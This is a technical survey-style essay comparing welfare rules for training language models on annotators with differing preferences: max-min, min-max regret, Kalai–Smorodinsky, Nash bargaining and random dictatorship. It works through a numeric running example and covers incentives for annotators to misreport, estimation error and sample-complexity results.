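Max-min looks very different from a weighted sum, but it is a weighted sum whose weights come from the problem. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on the smallest. Therefore

max_π min_k V_k(π) = max_π min_w Σ w_k V_k(π).

The attainable set is convex, and the sum is linear both in the weights and in the values. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows us to swap the order:

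max_π min_w Σ w_k V_k(π) = min_w max_π Σ w_k V_k(π).

On the right, a utilitarian developer finds the best policy for each set of weights, and the weights are then chosen to make the highest weighted sum as low as possible. In the running example, that sum is 0.80 when type 1 has a weight of 0.8 and 0.65 when the weights are equal. Its minimum is 0.636, when type 1 has a weight of 7/11 and type 2 has 4/11. These weights come from the frontier between A and B, where type 1 gives up 0.4 for every 0.7 that type 2 gains, and they don't depend on the 80/20 split. A type whose value lies above the minimum gets a weight of zero.

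A developer can also use the equation to check training. With equal weights, no policy scores above 0.65, so no policy can give both types more than 0.65. If a policy gives the worse-off type 0.63, further training can raise the lower of the two rewards by at most 0.02.

All mixtures of A and B tie when type 1 has a weight of 7/11, but a KL penalty makes the optimum unique. For β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the implied weights are about 0.52 for type 1 and 0.48 for type 2. The policy answers A 19% of the time, B 68% and C 13%, and both types get an expected reward of about 0.60.

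The weights can also represent a population whose makeup the developer doesn't know. The max-min policy guarantees an average of at least 0.636 whatever the mix of the two types among future users, so a developer can have reason to use it without being an egalitarian. Chakraborty and colleagues connect max-min to distributionally robust optimization, which seeks good performance under the worst case in a set of possible populations. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) start from a similar concern that training data are fixed while users' preferences vary by region and change over time.

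### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the rule into a training loop, which starts once the reward models for the types are ready:

1. Estimate the average reward that the current policy earns from each type.
2. Pick the type with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that type's reward minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.
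4. Return to step 1.

In the running example, training starts from a uniform policy, which leaves type 1 slightly worse off than type 2 (0.53 against 0.57). The first updates therefore help type 1, the majority, by making A more likely. Type 2 soon falls behind, and updates then help it instead. If the steps are small, the policy settles near the max-min optimum, and the share of updates for each type approaches that type's implied weight. With β = 0.1, this weight is about 52% for type 1.

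None of these steps normalizes the rewards, so the arbitrary constants in the fitted rewards can decide which type step 2 picks.

To motivate the method, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward model fits each type. With an 80/20 split, the pooled model fits an average choice probability that is four times as far from the minority's probability as from the majority's. They call the result an impossibility theorem for training on a single reward. It is a good reason to fit separate reward models, but it doesn't favor max-min over a weighted sum of those rewards. Any compromise gives some type less than its own best policy would. In the running example, even the max-min policy gives each type 0.636, when its own best is 1.

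Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the film-review data described earlier, with 80% of the annotators in the majority that wants positive sentiment and 20% in the minority that wants short texts. After training on a pooled reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. After max-min training, its reviews were both positive and short. The two groups hardly conflict, however, since a short positive review suits both. The experiment shows that pooled training can overlook a minority even when satisfying it would barely lower the majority's reward. It is less informative about cases where raising one type's reward lowers another's.

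The second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the annotators. GPT-4 followed one instruction from a pair of opposed instructions. In one pair, the choice was between preferring responses that an elementary school student could easily understand and preferring those that only a PhD student in the field could. Other pairs contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly, witty answers with unfriendly ones. The researchers compared max-min training with pooled training at majority-to-minority ratios from 1:1 to 10:1 and report that max-min did better.

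The test set had 50 instances, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a ten-point gap between two methods could easily be chance. The max-min model also used separate reward models as well as a different welfare function. Training on a weighted sum of the same type rewards would have shown how much of the improvement came from the max-min rule.

### Measuring each type against its own best

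A type's reward can be low even under a policy trained for it alone. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore propose minimizing the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared policy. Any constant added to a type's fitted reward appears in both terms and cancels.

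An example with two users and three responses shows how max-min differs from min-max regret. The first user's rewards for the three responses are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the second user's are 0, 10 and 1. Max-min selects the third response because it gives the worse-off user, the first, the highest reward. Compared with the second response, this raises the first user's reward by only 0.01 and lowers the second user's by 9. Min-max regret selects the second response, where the largest regret is 0.01.

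Their method doesn't need explicit reward models. If π_k is the policy trained for type k alone, β log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) recovers that type's reward up to a constant, by the same algebra as in the previous section. With one trained policy per type, Chidambaram and colleagues can compute how much type k would regret the use of type j's policy:

R_kj = β · (E_{y∼π_k}[log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y))] − E_{y∼π_j}[log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y))]).

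These numbers form the payoff table of a zero-sum game. One player chooses how to mix the types' own policies, and the other chooses the type with the most regret. An algorithm repeatedly shifts the first player's weights toward policies that reduce regret and the second player's toward types whose regret is still high. Averaging the mixing weights over many rounds gives an approximate solution.

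Searching only mixtures of the types' own policies takes little compute, but it can miss the best compromise. In the running example without a KL penalty, type 1's own policy always answers A and type 2's always answers C. The best mixture chooses between them with equal probability, which leaves each type with a regret of 0.5. Answering A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise would lower both regrets to 0.364, but neither type's policy ever answers B. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a version that trains a new policy directly to minimize the largest regret. This policy could learn to answer B, but it requires another round of training.

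The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, comes from bargaining theory. It uses two numbers for each type: its zero point d_k, which it gets if there is no agreement, and m_k, the most it could get from any policy that leaves every type at or above its zero point. With two types, the solution is the efficient policy that gives both the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

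(V_1 − d_1)/(m_1 − d_1) = (V_2 − d_2)/(m_2 − d_2).

If each type's zero point is its worst candidate response, m_k is its reward for its best one, and its fraction of m_k is its range-normalized reward. For two types, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then max-min on range-normalized rewards. With three or more types, an efficient policy with equal fractions may not exist, and maximizing the lowest fraction is a natural extension. Min-max regret agrees with both when all types have the same gap between their best and worst rewards, even if their reward levels differ, because regret is then the same multiple of one minus the normalized reward for every type.

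In the running example, both types' rewards run from 0 to 1, so all these rules choose the same policy. They choose different policies when we rescale type 2's rewards.

| Rule, without KL penalty | Type 2's rewards divided by 10 | Original rewards | Type 2's rewards multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min on raw rewards | C 84%, B 16% | A 9%, B 91% | A 86%, B 14% |
| Min-max regret | A 79%, B 21% | A 9%, B 91% | C 72%, B 28% |
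| Kalai–Smorodinsky, zero at worst response | A 9%, B 91% | A 9%, B 91% | A 9%, B 91% |

Larger rewards reduce type 2's influence under max-min, because it looks better off, but increase its influence under min-max regret, because it has more to lose. Kalai–Smorodinsky is unaffected, which is an advantage if the scale only reflects how consistently annotators answered, but a drawback if it reflects how much they care. For the two users above, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the third response a probability of 36%, which lowers the second user's average reward by about 3.2 to benefit the first user, who hardly cares which response is chosen.

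The choice of zero point also matters. If it is the value of a uniform reference policy, type 1 could get at most 0.676, and type 2 at most 0.733, without making the other type worse off than under that policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy then answers B about 95% of the time and A otherwise, which gives each type 60% of its largest possible gain.

### What the majority gives up

Max-min allows any loss to better-off types for any gain to the worst-off type, as long as the better-off types stay above the minimum. Compared with always answering A, the max-min policy in the running example lowers the reward of each type 1 member by 0.364 and raises the reward of each type 2 member by 0.636. For every 100 people, the total loss is 29 and the total gain is 13. Many people would accept that trade. The trade is much harder to defend when type 2's rewards are ten times smaller. Switching from always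 answering B to the max-min policy then lowers each type 1 member's reward from 0.6 to 0.095 and raises each type 2 member's reward from 0.07 to 0.095. For every 100 people, the total loss is about 40 and the total gain is 0.5.

Fitted rewards don't measure how well people's lives are going. A type whose fitted rewards all lie between 0 and 0.1 probably has weak preferences or answers inconsistently, and neither makes it badly off. This weakens the egalitarian reply that someone at 0.07 is worse off than someone at 0.6 and so has the stronger claim. The example is therefore a better argument against using max-min on raw fitted rewards than against egalitarianism.

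Applying the rule to averages over all prompts also sacrifices less reward than applying it to each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts are like the running example, and on the other half the policy can give either 0.1 to type 1 or 0.9 to type 2. Applying max-min to each prompt gives both types 0.636 on the first kind and 0.09 on the second, an average of 0.363. If the developer instead maximizes the lower overall average, the policy always favors type 2 on the second kind of prompt and answers A 91% of the time on the first. Both types then average 0.482. As under the utilitarian rule, the policy favors the type with more at stake on each kind of prompt, but neither type can fall behind overall.

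A developer can combine the two rules by maximizing (1 − λ) times the population average plus λ times the lowest value. With λ = 0.5, the max-min policy still wins in the original example, scoring 0.636 against 0.61 for B and 0.40 for A. When type 2's rewards are ten times smaller, however, A wins with 0.40, while B scores 0.28 and the max-min policy 0.095. The mixture thus protects type 2 when it has much to gain, but not when a small gain for type 2 would require a large loss for others. Someone has to choose λ, though, and comparisons contain no information about the right value.

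### Spurious and badly estimated types

Because the worst-off type can take all the weight, one mistaken reward model can make the policy worse for everyone. Suppose the clustering method groups together annotators who clicked at random. Their fitted rewards will be nearly the same for every response. If those rewards are low, this group becomes the worst-off type and no policy can raise its reward much, so max-min with a KL penalty stays at the reference policy.

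Min-max regret works well when a type is indifferent between all responses, because that type has no regret and so does not affect the choice of policy. Kalai–Smorodinsky is a poor choice in this case because its range normalization magnifies the noise in that type's rewards.

Ordinary estimation errors can also make max-min favor a type that isn't actually behind. Suppose all types truly have the same value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the lowest estimate will be 0.85s too low with three types and 1.54s too low with ten. Small types usually have less data and larger errors, so they are more likely to appear worst off by mistake.

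The max-min policy also depends on how finely the developer divides the population. Splitting a type into two with identical reward models changes nothing under max-min, though it would double that type's influence in an equally weighted sum. Splitting it into subgroups with different rewards can lower the minimum but never raise it, because the type's reward is an average of the subgroups' rewards and the lowest of them can't exceed that average. With enough subdivision, the policy is chosen to raise the reward of the single worst-off annotator.

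Developers could require a minimum number of annotators before counting a type, or check that the type reappears in a fresh sample. But a minimum works against max-min's main purpose if it excludes a small group whose preferences are real. Developers could also improve the estimates for small types by learning features shared with larger ones, as SharedRep-RLHF does.

### Misreporting

Everything so far assumes that annotators answer honestly. Park and colleagues point to online ratings, where people give extreme scores to pull the average toward their own view. Suppose one annotator thinks response A should have a probability of 0.5, another thinks it should be 0.1, and the developer averages their answers to get 0.3. If the first annotator reports 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.5, the probability that annotator wanted.

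Under max-min, a type can sometimes gain by understating its preferences. In the running example, with each type's reward set to zero at its worst response, type 2 would do better to feign indifference. If its members choose C over A in 52% of comparisons instead of 73%, their fitted rewards shrink to about a tenth of their size. Type 2 then looks badly off, so the policy answers C 84% of the time, and type 2's real value rises from 0.64 to 0.95. Under min-max regret, its members would do better to exaggerate their preferences in their answers, because stretching their fitted rewards tenfold raises their real value to 0.92.

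Kalai–Smorodinsky removes both of these incentives, but a type can still gain by lying about its second choice. If type 1 makes B look as if it were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the probability of A rises from 9% to 23%, and type 1's real value rises from 0.64 to 0.69. Its members would have to choose A over B in 65% of comparisons instead of 60%, and B over C in 60% instead of 65%. This change would be very hard to detect. A bigger lie can backfire. If type 1 makes B look worthless, the policy picks A or C with equal probability, and type 1's real value falls to 0.5.

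Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated in this way. In their example, one annotator's real rewards for responses a and b are 1/2 and 3/4, and the other's are 1/2 and 3/8. Max-min selects a. The first annotator then pretends to dislike a feature that only a has, which lowers that annotator's apparent reward for a to 0. Max-min switches to b, and the first annotator's real reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This assumes that the policy always gives the same response. If it can randomize, it gives b 57% of the time after the lie, and the first annotator's real reward rises to only 0.64 on average.

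The utilitarian rule has the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one annotator wipes out nearly all of the average reward under Zhong and colleagues' utilitarian method by claiming to care intensely about a certain feature. Nobody really cares about that feature, but it accompanies a response that is slightly better for that annotator.

Switching to a rule that makes honesty every annotator's best strategy can greatly lower the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a voting rule immune to strategic voting must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different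 favorite response worth 1 to them, all ten value a common second choice at 0.99, and every other response is worth almost nothing to them. Following one annotator's preferences gives an average reward of about 0.1, while the common second choice would give 0.99. The loss is even larger by the egalitarian measure, because the lowest reward falls from 0.99 to nearly zero.

Park and colleagues use payments to get around this limit. Annotators report probabilities over answers instead of picking one, and they are charged for each report in a way that makes honesty the best strategy, much as in certain sealed-bid auctions. This requires annotators to care about both money and the final policy in a way the designer can model. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and use a median instead. They represent each annotator's reward as a list of feature weights, take the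 median weight for each feature, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result given the uncertainty in the estimates. An annotator who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. If the developer can adjust each feature of the policy independently, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator.

But a median gives a minority no protection. If 80% of annotators share one list of weights and 20% share another, the median weight for every feature is the majority's, however strongly the minority feels. The guarantee of high average reward also fails in this case. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of an 80/20 split. If the majority gives a feature a weight of −1 and the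 minority gives it 6, the average is 0.4 but the median is −1, so the policy moves in the wrong direction even by the utilitarian standard.

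## The Nash rule: maximizing the product of gains

The utilitarian rule can leave a small type with nothing, and the egalitarian rule can take a lot from a large type to give a little to a small one. The Nash rule limits both kinds of loss by weighing percentage changes. It maximizes the weighted product of the types' gains over their zero points or, equivalently, the weighted sum of the logarithms:

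maximize over π: Σ w_k log(V_k(π) − d_k).

With 80/20 weights, a 1% increase in type 1's gain counts as much as a 4% increase in type 2's.

### How the weights change during training

Taking the gradient of this objective with respect to the policy gives

Σ [w_k / (V_k − d_k)] · ∇V_k.

This is the gradient of a weighted sum, except that each type's weight is w_k/(V_k − d_k), which rises as the type's gain shrinks. Suppose both zero points are 0 and the policy answers A 98% of the time and B otherwise. The values are 0.992 and 0.014, so type 1's reward has a weight of 0.81 and type 2's has a weight of 14.3. The next updates therefore mostly help type 2. At the optimum, where the policy answers A and B equally often, the weights are 1 and 0.57. With weights in this 7 to 4 ratio, a utilitarian would be indifferent between A and B. The Nash rule always gives every type some weight, whereas max-min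 training would give type 1 none until type 2 caught up.

*TriAlign* (2026) uses a related objective to keep a language model from favoring the majority or the best-served social groups. It adds the logarithm of the Nash product to the groups' average return, which gives each group a fixed weight and a second weight that rises as the group falls behind. But the average depends on the scale of each group's rewards, so the combined objective does too.

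Nash-MTL applies bargaining to gradients instead of values. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) combines it with GRPO. In this version, the developer computes a gradient for each objective at every step and chooses weights so that each objective's weight times its improvement is about 1. The zero point is therefore "no change at this step". If the objectives were annotator types, a type with a value of 0.9 would have the same claim to further progress as a type with a value of 0.1.

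### Scale and the KL penalty

Multiplying type k's rewards by a positive number s multiplies its zero point and its gain by s as well. Its term in the sum becomes

w_k log(s · (V_k − d_k)) = w_k log s + w_k log(V_k − d_k).

The first part is the same for every policy, so the optimum does not change. This remains true if the developer subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the sum of logarithms. With this penalty, one more unit of divergence raises the objective if it multiplies every gain by more than e^β, because the weights sum to 1.

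The result is different if the developer subtracts the penalty from the product itself. Multiplying type k's rewards by s then multiplies the product by s^(w_k) but doesn't change the penalty, which has the same effect as dividing β by s^(w_k). For example, with β = 0.5, a uniform reference policy and zero points of 0, maximizing the penalized product gives C a probability of 18%. Multiplying type 1's rewards by 10 reduces this to about 1%. With the logarithmic form, C's probability is 13% in both cases.

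Because of this invariance, a type's strength of preference has no effect on its influence. If type 2's rewards were really ten times smaller, the policy would still answer B half the time. Each member of type 1 would lose 0.2 compared with always answering A, and each member of type 2 would gain only 0.035. For every 100 people, the total loss would be 16 and the total gain 0.7.

A type therefore gains nothing by scaling all of its preferences by the same factor, but it can still gain by misrepresenting how much it values its second choice. If type 1 makes B appear to be worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the probability of A rises from 50% to 67%, and the policy's true value to type 1 rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

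### Nash's bargaining axioms

The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which concerns two people who can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. If they fail to agree, both get a fallback known as the disagreement point. Nash showed that only one solution meets four conditions:

- Pareto efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
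- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: shifting or rescaling either person's utilities does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some other options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Arrow's condition of the same name concerns how society ranks two options, while Nash's concerns which option the bargainers choose from a set.

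The running example shows how the proof works. Suppose the types have equal weights and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The product of their values is largest at B, where it is 0.42. Scale invariance allows us to divide type 1's rewards by 0.6 and type 2's by 0.7, which moves B to (1, 1), A to (1.67, 0) and C to (0, 1.43). Every attainable pair now has a sum of at most 2. In a larger problem where every nonnegative pair with a sum of at most 2 is attainable, the types' positions are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1). Removing the extra options brings back the original problem, and by independence (1, 1) remains the choice. The argument works for any convex attainable set, because rescaling the point with the highest product to (1, 1) always leaves every attainable pair with a sum of at most 2.

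Each axiom is needed. Without efficiency, a rule that never reaches an agreement would also qualify. Without scale invariance, leximin would qualify too, and without symmetry, any weights would be allowed. For annotator types, the weights that symmetry implies depend on who the bargainers are. If they are the two types, the weights are equal. If they are 100 annotators, 80 of them from type 1, the product is V_1^80 · V_2^20, so the rule chooses the same policy as one that weights the types 80/20.

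Critics dispute the independence condition most. Suppose a content filter limits A to one answer in eleven. Type 1's best possible result falls from 1 to 0.636, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.64, 0.64) to (0.48, 0.76), although its original choice is still allowed. With equal weights, the Nash policy answers B both before and after the change. In a negotiation, losing your best option weakens your position, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky shift seems reasonable. But *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025), which proposes a weaker version of the axiom for such cases, concedes that the criticism loses its force where a welfare function is given from outside. A developer who has chosen a welfare function and wants to treat types fairly has little reason to reward a strong bargaining position.

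*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derives the solution from a model of negotiation. Later work replaced this with a model in which two agents take turns making offers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that their agreement approaches the Nash solution as both become more patient. In its example, two agents divide a pie. The first values a share x at x, and the second values the remainder at √(1 − x). The Nash solution maximizes x√(1 − x), so the first agent gets two thirds. The egalitarian solution would give that agent 62%, and an unweighted sum 75%. Annotator types never negotiate, so these models support the rule only if what the types would have agreed to is a good guide to what they should get.

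Training has to compare policies that are far from the best one, so a developer needs a welfare function, which ranks every option, rather than a bargaining solution, which picks only one agreement. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) extended Nash's bargaining solution to such a ranking in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They assumed that there is an alternative, the origin, which is among the worst states for everyone, and proved that ranking options by the product of gains over the origin meets several criteria for a reasonable social ranking. The origin differs from Nash's disagreement point, which may be quite good for some of the people involved.

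### What each type is guaranteed

When the zero points are 0 and no reward is negative, the Nash policy guarantees each type a minimum share of its best possible value. To derive this, let π be the Nash policy and π′ any alternative. Because the attainable set is convex, the developer can follow π′ with a small probability ε and π otherwise. Type k's value then changes by ε(V_k(π′) − V_k(π)), so the objective changes at the rate

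Σ w_k (V_k(π′) − V_k(π)) / V_k(π).

This can't be positive, because π is already optimal. The weights sum to 1, so

Σ w_k V_k(π′) / V_k(π) ≤ 1.

This is the proportional-fairness inequality. It means that no alternative policy raises the types' values in percentage terms, averaged with weights w_k. In the running example, π gives (0.8, 0.35). For A the sum is 0.8 · 1/0.8 = 1, for B it is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and for C it is 0.57.

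Now let π′ be the policy that is best for type k, and call type k's value under it m_k. The other terms in the sum are at least zero, so w_k m_k / V_k(π) is at most 1, and therefore

V_k(π) ≥ w_k m_k.

Under the Nash rule, each type gets at least its share w_k of its best attainable value, here at least 0.8 for type 1 and 0.2 for type 2. A lottery that picks each type's favorite response with probability w_k gives exactly these amounts, while the Nash policy uses B to raise type 2's value to 0.35. Without B, the Nash policy would be the same as the lottery, choosing A 80% of the time and C 20%.

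Neither of the previous two rules offers this guarantee. The size-weighted utilitarian policy gives type 2 nothing, and the egalitarian policy gives type 1 only 0.636, less than the guaranteed 0.8. The guarantee also covers groups of types. If several types make up 30% of the total weight, no policy can multiply all their values by more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The guarantee is weak for small types, since one with 2% of the weight might get only 2% of its best value.

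### How much depends on the zero point

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the disagreement point as each agent's fallback, which designers have to specify but usually leave implicit. The next table shows how much it matters in the running example by comparing three zero points, both with types weighted by group size and with types weighted equally. The first zero point is each type's reward from its own worst response. The second is its reward under a reference policy that answers A, B and C equally often, and the third is its reward under a reference policy that answers A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%.

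| Zero points (type 1, type 2) | Policy with 80/20 weights | Values | Policy with equal weights | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response (0, 0) | A 50%, B 50% | 0.80, 0.35 | B | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Uniform reference (0.53, 0.57) | A 12%, B 88% | 0.65, 0.62 | A 1%, B 99% | 0.60, 0.69 |
| Reference that favors A (0.82, 0.24) | A 64%, B 36% | 0.85, 0.26 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.84, 0.28 |

With 80/20 weights, replacing the worst response with the uniform reference raises type 2's value from 0.35 to 0.62. This is close to the egalitarian result of 0.636, even though type 1 has four times the weight. But if the reference already favors type 1, type 2 gets only 0.28, even with equal weights.

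A reference policy has this effect because it sets each type's zero point, and the Nash rule excludes any policy that leaves a type below its zero point, whatever the others would gain. Under the uniform reference, type 2 must get at least 0.567, which limits type 1 to 0.676 however large its weight is. The weights only determine how to divide the improvement over the reference, which is small in this example. With 80/20 weights, type 1 gets 80% of the largest gain it could have without pushing type 2 below its zero point, and type 2 gets 30% of the largest gain it could have under the same constraint for type 1.

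The worst-response zero point is closer to Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, and it gives no type a veto, because no policy can fall below it. A developer who wants group size to matter should therefore prefer a low zero point. A developer who uses the existing model as the zero point should have a reason to think each type is entitled to what it now gets.

### When no policy improves on the zero point for every type

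If the reference policy is Pareto efficient, no policy gives every type a gain, so the sum of logarithms is undefined or minus infinity everywhere. Adding types makes this more likely because each added type must also gain, and even a spurious type can block a change that every real type wants.

Maximizing the product without checking the signs can make everyone worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Suppose the zero points are (0.8, 0.35), the types have equal weights, and the policy answers A 72.5% of the time and C otherwise. Both types lose 0.075, but the product is positive, so an optimizer would choose this policy over the reference, where the product is 0. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) explains that the classical search covers only solutions that improve on the disagreement point for every objective.

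The same problem appears at the start of ordinary training if the reference policy is the zero point. Training starts from the reference policy, so all gains are zero and the weights w_k/(V_k − d_k) are infinite. A developer could first maximize the lowest gain until every type is above its zero point, and then switch to the Nash rule. Lowering the zero points slightly also makes the logarithms finite, but if the reference policy is efficient, the policy will hardly move. For example, with 80/20 weights and zero points 0.01 below the reference values of (0.8, 0.35), the values change by less than 0.005. To change the policy substantially in that case, the developer has to choose a much lower zero point and accept that some types will do worse than under the reference policy.

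Another option is to average over prompts before applying the rule. Suppose the policy can side with either type on each prompt. When the policy sides with it, type 1 gains 1 on any prompt, while type 2 gains 4 on a fifth of the prompts and 0.25 on the rest. Each type would therefore average 1 if the policy always sided with it. A reference policy that chooses between them by a fair coin toss gives both types an average of 0.5, and no change on any single prompt helps both. But if the policy sides with type 2 on the prompts where type 2 gains 4 and with type 1 on the others, both types average 0.8. This is the Nash optimum with equal weights.

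Elokda and colleagues make a similar argument about traffic. If one driver is often in a hurry and another only rarely, the second should have priority on those rare days, even when nobody can compare the two drivers' needs. They concede that in many one-off problems the Nash rule allocates resources at random, because it ignores differences in scale between people. Over many decisions, however, it can take into account that the same person cares more on some occasions than on others. For a language model, this requires each annotator type's rewards to keep the same zero point and unit across all prompts, and comparisons within single prompts only partly establish these.

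### The welfare of averages and the average of welfare

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) take the product before averaging. They study agents that serve several users over a sequence of actions, and they want each sequence to be fair, not just the average over many sequences. In the running example, this means taking the product for each response and then averaging. Responses A and C each give one of the types 0, so their products are 0 and the policy always answers B. This protects type 2 on every prompt, but it can rule out trades across prompts like the one above.

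Their version is much harder to compute in general. They show that even approximating the optimum closely is NP-hard, by turning the problem of dividing indivisible goods among people into a reinforcement learning task in which each step gives one item to one user. When the welfare function applies to average rewards instead, the best randomized policy is efficient to compute. The difficulty comes from rewards that accumulate over many steps, so it doesn't arise when a language model gives one answer to one prompt, because the product for each response is then an ordinary reward. It could matter for an assistant that makes repeated choices for the same group. In one of their examples, a household shopping assistant has to remember whose favorite dessert it bought in previous weeks.

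### Learning the Nash policy from comparisons

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the rewards. Zhong and colleagues analyze how well a developer can do with rewards estimated from a fixed set of comparisons, using the Nash rule as their main case. The comparisons come from what they call parties, which can be individuals or groups, and the developer knows which party made each one. All parties have equal weight, and each makes n comparisons.

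They use the linear rewards and the constant C_0 described earlier, and assume that the parties' weights on the d features vary along only r shared directions, where r is much smaller than d. For example, a response might have thousands of features while the parties differ only in how much they value brevity, warmth and caution. The developer doesn't know these directions in advance, but comparisons from all the parties help find them.

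The algorithm first fits the shared directions and each party's position along them. It then constructs a set of rewards around each party's estimate, all consistent with the data. It scores each policy by the lowest Nash product that any combination of these rewards gives, and selects the policy with the highest score. This approach, known as pessimism, prevents the algorithm from choosing a policy just because an uncertain estimate is too high.

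Pessimism can also give a party with little data more influence, because its rewards are uncertain. If the algorithm lowered type 2's value by 0.1 for every policy in the running example, this would have the same effect as raising its zero point by 0.1. With zero points otherwise at 0 and 80/20 weights, type 2's real value would rise from 0.35 to 0.43.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

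C* · √[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where M is the number of parties. The coefficient C* is large when some party's comparisons say little about the responses that the optimal policy would give. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than roughly C*·√(r/n), which leaves a gap of about √r even in the most favorable case.

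Fitting each party separately would give an error of about √(d/n), so the bound for shared directions improves on this only if the number of parties, M, is larger than r² log(d). With 4,096 features and two shared directions, that means more than 33 parties. The result is therefore more useful to a developer who treats many individual annotators as parties than to one who has sorted them into a few types.

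The same bound holds for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice between the three is mainly a question of values rather than statistical difficulty. That conclusion depends on C_0 keeping every party's value well above zero. An error in party m's value changes the geometric mean in proportion to 1/V_m, so a party with a value close to zero would make the Nash rule very sensitive to estimation error. The bound includes this sensitivity only in its unstated constant.

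They also prove that the policy is approximately Pareto efficient, but this guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of parties. With 24 parties, a 10% improvement for one party raises the geometric mean by only 0.4%, so a policy can have a nearly optimal geometric mean and still miss a sizable benefit for one party.

All these guarantees compare the chosen policy with the best deterministic policy. In the running example with a single prompt and zero points of 0, the best deterministic policy always answers B, while the best randomized policy sometimes answers A. The restriction to deterministic policies matters less with many prompts, because a deterministic policy can answer A on some and B on others.

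Their simulation illustrates this with three equally likely prompts, nine possible responses, and 24 parties in three groups of eight. Each group has its own favorite response, and a fourth response is a mild compromise. With the rewards they list, the utilitarian policy gives the first group its favorite on all three prompts. Before adding C_0, the groups' average values are about 3.33, −0.42 and −0.58. The best Nash policy gives each group its favorite on one prompt, for values of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58, and never uses the compromise. This result depends on their choice of C_0 = 8.5. With C_0 = 50, the Nash rule would choose the utilitarian policy.

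Half the parties in each group supplied n comparisons and the other half 2n, with n between 150 and 3,000. Zhong and colleagues repeated each setting 100 times and compared their method with three others. One fitted each party separately, and the other two fitted a pooled reward model, weighting either every comparison or every party equally. Their method came closest to the best Nash welfare at every sample size. Separate fitting improved with more data, but both pooled models stayed well below the optimum. At n = 150, the error in the estimated rewards was 0.399 with shared directions and 0.622 with separate fitting. At n = 3,000, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225.

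Their policy also came closer to the best utilitarian and egalitarian welfare than the pooled model, which weighted all comparisons equally, even though they had not trained their policy for either rule. This is good evidence for keeping the parties' rewards separate, but weaker evidence for the Nash rule, because they did not train policies for the other two rules on the same separate rewards. The simulation also generated its data from the model that the method assumes, with honest annotators and correct party labels. Clustering would assign some annotators to the wrong type, and the analysis does not cover the resulting errors.

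## Proportional rules: influence according to share

In the simplest proportional rule, the developer picks a type at random, with probability w_k for type k, and gives the answer that type likes best. Economists call this random dictatorship. Like the Nash rule, it guarantees each type at least its share w_k of its best attainable value, but it requires much less information.

### A lottery over types

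In the running example, random dictatorship answers A 80% of the time and C 20%, so the values are 0.8 and 0.2. The developer needs to know only each type's share and favorite response, not a zero point or a unit. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-identical responses, called clones in voting theory, to be common among a chatbot's candidate answers, and warn that clones can change the winner under some voting rules. Under random dictatorship, adding two more wordings of C still leaves type 2 with 20% of the answers.

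The lottery also removes the incentive to lie. A type's report matters only when the lottery picks that type, and an honest report then secures its favorite outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) proves this for a system that chooses between pairs of options, assuming that people's rewards are weighted sums of known features. Annotators can still gain influence by registering twice. Max-min prevents this because it ignores group size.

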